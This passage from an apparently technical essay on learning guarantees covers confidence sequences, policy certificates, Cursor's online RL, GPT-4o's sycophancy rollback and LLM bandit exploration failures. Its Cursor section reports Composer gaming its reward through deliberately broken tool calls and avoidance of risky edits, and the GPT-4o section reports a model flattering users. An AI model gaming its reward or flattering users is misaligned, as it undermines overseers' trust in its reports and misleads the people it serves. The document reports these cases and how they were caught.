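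This works only if every action that the policy of interest might take had some chance of being chosen when the data were logged, and if those probabilities are known. Thompson sampling qualifies if the operator can calculate its probabilities, but UCB does not, because past data fully determine its choice. A response-adaptive clinical trial, which assigns more patients to the treatment that seems to be working, qualifies if it randomises every patient and records the probabilities used. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that researchers could then estimate treatment effects while such a trial is still running.

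The other condition is that earlier actions do not influence later users or their outcomes. This is plausible for separate patients but doubtful for a chatbot, because its answers affect what the same person asks later.

If the policy's value drifts, the betting interval can fail to contain the true average, as happened in one simulation after the value changed abruptly at round 1,000. A different construction in the same paper remains valid under any drift, but it estimates the average value so far, which can stay high after recent performance drops. If a policy succeeds with 70 per cent of the first 990,000 users and 50 per cent of the next 10,000, its average so far is still 69.8 per cent.

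The operator should report recent windows beside the totals, or start a new confidence sequence with each version. Multiple sequences have to share one failure probability, as repeated tests before a policy switch do. The operator can't calculate sliding regret without the true means, so the nearest practical substitute is a window of observed success rates.

### Policy certificates

Comparing versions can only give a lower bound on the gap. *Policy Certificates* proposes that the algorithm itself supply an upper bound before each episode. In episode k it outputs a policy, an interval for that policy's value, and a number ε_k, the *certificate*, which is at least as large as the interval's width. The algorithm satisfies the stronger of the paper's two definitions, a "mistake IPOC bound" F, if with probability at least 1 − δ:

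- in every episode, the policy's value lies in the interval and its gap is at most ε_k;
- for every tolerance ε, at most F(ε) episodes have a certificate above ε.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could output the largest possible gap every time. The weaker definition limits the sum of the certificates instead of their number.

Optimistic algorithms can produce certificates with little extra computation, since they already calculate an upper bound on the best policy's value. The ORLC algorithm also calculates a lower bound on the value of the policy it is about to use, and the certificate is the difference between the two bounds.

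In a bandit, this difference is the width of the confidence interval of the arm the algorithm is about to pull. In the example with fixed rewards and a gap of 0.2, lil'UCB pulls the worse arm one last time after 226 million rounds. This certificate would be about 0.0004 in the round before and 0.40 just before the bad pull, so a doctor watching it would have seen the warning in time.

For tasks whose transition probabilities are the same at every step, the number of ORLC's certificates above ε is at most of order

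(SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε) · ln(1/δ),

up to other logarithmic factors. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that allows about 505,000 certificates above 1 and 5.5 million above 0.1, where the largest possible gap is 10. The bound implies a uniform-PAC bound of the same order and, like uniform-PAC, says nothing about when the bad episodes come. ORLC may explore a poor policy at any point in the run, provided its certificate reveals this. The certificate therefore informs the user without forcing the policy to improve.

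Within F(ε) + 1 episodes, the algorithm must output at least one certificate no larger than ε. If every episode poses the same task, the user can save the policy that came with that certificate and return to it whenever a later certificate is too high. Steier describes a similar use of certificates as a deployment gate. However, the episodes with high certificates are often the ones the agent would have learned from, so a user who always runs the saved policy instead may stop the learning.

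The experiment in *Policy Certificates* used a second algorithm, which satisfies only the weaker definition and is for tasks in which observed background information, such as a patient's history, affects the outcome. The simulated task had 10 states, 40 actions and five steps, with rewards that depended on ten background features. Halfway through the four million episodes, the experimenters changed the distribution of those features. The true gap and the certificates both jumped. The correlation between the two was 0.94.

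That result shows that certificates can reveal problems when unfamiliar users arrive, since the algorithm can detect that their features are new. Changes that don't appear in the features are harder to detect. If an infection became resistant to treatment A, the old data would still favor A and the certificate could stay low. Both algorithms also assume finitely many states, so their proofs do not cover a large language model.

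### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains some of its models on live user feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes one that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing no suggestion scores 0, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions to users. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

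The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. This amounts to only about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit is fewer interruptions. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million per cycle, which is enough to measure each version separately. The published comparison leaves out the versions users received between the old model and the new one.

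Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), the company first tests each new version for serious regressions. In a randomised comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Neither problem would have been visible from the recorded reward alone. Cursor noticed the second because it also tracked the share of responses with edits, which began to fall, and it then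 changed the reward.

Testing an update on a comparison group can miss problems, as happened with GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

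The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI had saved the old version, the problem lasted only a few days. Adding users to the trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions change over time.

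None of these cases tests a ULI guarantee. Nobody knows how well the best possible coding model or chatbot would perform, so nobody can calculate any version's gap.

### Language models that abandon the best option

In a simulated bandit, the experimenter knows the true means and can measure every gap. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on one. The best of five arms gave a reward 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 40 per cent. In each round, the model received a description of the task and the results so far, and picked an arm.

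The main finding was a high rate of *suffix failures*, runs in which the agent never picks the best arm again after a given round, usually the halfway point. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 failed in this way in 5 of 10 runs of 100 rounds, and in those runs it lost 0.2 in each of the last 50 rounds. Its median reward was still higher than UCB's, because some runs found the best arm early and stayed with it, and 100 rounds were too few for the failures to lower the median. Over 500 rounds, more than 60 per cent of runs failed and the average reward was clearly worse.

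The only combination of model and prompt that worked well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's results and an instruction to reason step by step. Two other GPT-4 set-ups avoided suffix failures by picking all the arms about equally often to the end, so a low failure rate is not enough without a good total reward.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on bandit tasks and rewarded some of them for making the same choice as UCB. One of those models picked the best arm in 85.7 per cent of rounds, against 80.6 per cent for UCB, but had suffix failures in six of 64 runs, against three for UCB. Its written reasoning suggests that this happened because the model had settled on a bonus that depends only on an arm's own number of pulls. Without UCB's ln t, an abandoned arm's bonus never grows. Removing ln t also lets a uniform-PAC algorithm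 stop making mistakes, but that algorithm's intervals are wide enough to protect the best arm from being abandoned.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes a way to get a model to explore without further training. The model lists several possible actions, and the method scores them by the probability the model assigns to each. It then chooses among them at random, with less randomness as the run goes on. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent never picked the best arm in the second half of the run.

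| Experiment | Agent | Rounds | Runs | Suffix failures | UCB, same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | GPT-4, simplest prompt | 100 | 10 | 50% | 2% |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | GPT-4, best prompt | 200 | 40 | 3% | 2% |
| *When Greedy Wins* | Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to imitate UCB | 300 | 64 | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Gurjar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, no randomness in its output | 500 | 20 | 90% | 1.1% |
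| Gurjar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B with DORA | 500 | 20 | 0% | 1.1% |

DORA's regret was still higher than UCB's, at 28.7 against 17.6.

Newer models do better on easy tasks. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model picked the better of two arms 95 to 98 per cent of the time when their output was close to deterministic. But they rarely rechecked the other arm, and when both arms were equally good they tended to stay with the first one they tried. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models use existing data well in small tasks and less well in medium-sized ones. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had 50 rounds to learn which of two other agents was better to delegate to. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse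 one, and did not reconsider.

These experiments show that an average over runs can hide a group of runs in which every late round is bad. Anyone who plans to let a language model learn from its own results can first check for such runs in a simulation. The experiments are not tests of ULI either, although the gaps are known, because the illustrative limit 5/√t permits a gap of 0.2 until round 625 and the longest run had 500 rounds.

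### When a mistake cannot be undone

All the measures so far assume that the agent can carry on after a bad round. Suppose its policy adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per round of an unrecoverable disaster. The gap, measured as this extra chance, is 0.00001, far below the 0.005 that 5/√t permits at round 1,000,000. But the chance of surviving a million rounds is only about 1 in 22,000. Even a limit of 0.001/√t, 5,000 times tighter than 5/√t, would permit an 86 per cent chance of disaster over those rounds.

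Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply instead of adding. In their model, the payoff μ_t in round t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret is

R_T = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

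They require both this total and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Ordinary regret bounds only make the *average* loss approach zero. Plaut and colleagues note that the Nash regret of Barman and colleagues has the same limitation, because its geometric mean controls the average chance of catastrophe and not the total.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality it sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can instead use the similarity between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action is right in one situation, the payoff lost by taking it in another is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

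Under this assumption alone, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. There are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess lowers the product only slightly, but there are enough wrong guesses to drive it to zero.

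Success is possible if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard theory of online learning. For some classes, the situations must also be partly random, so that an adversary cannot choose them exactly. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the candidate disagrees with the mentor, which keeps wrong actions rare. It asks for help in some rounds at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take, which keeps the loss from each wrong action small.

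If n numbers describe each situation, the regret over T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. For a million rounds and n = 1, ignoring those factors, the bounds are 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for questions. With n = 10, they are about 0.5 and 720,000, so the agent could still ask questions in about 72% of rounds.

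The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is, since regret compares the agent's performance with the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to deploy the system.
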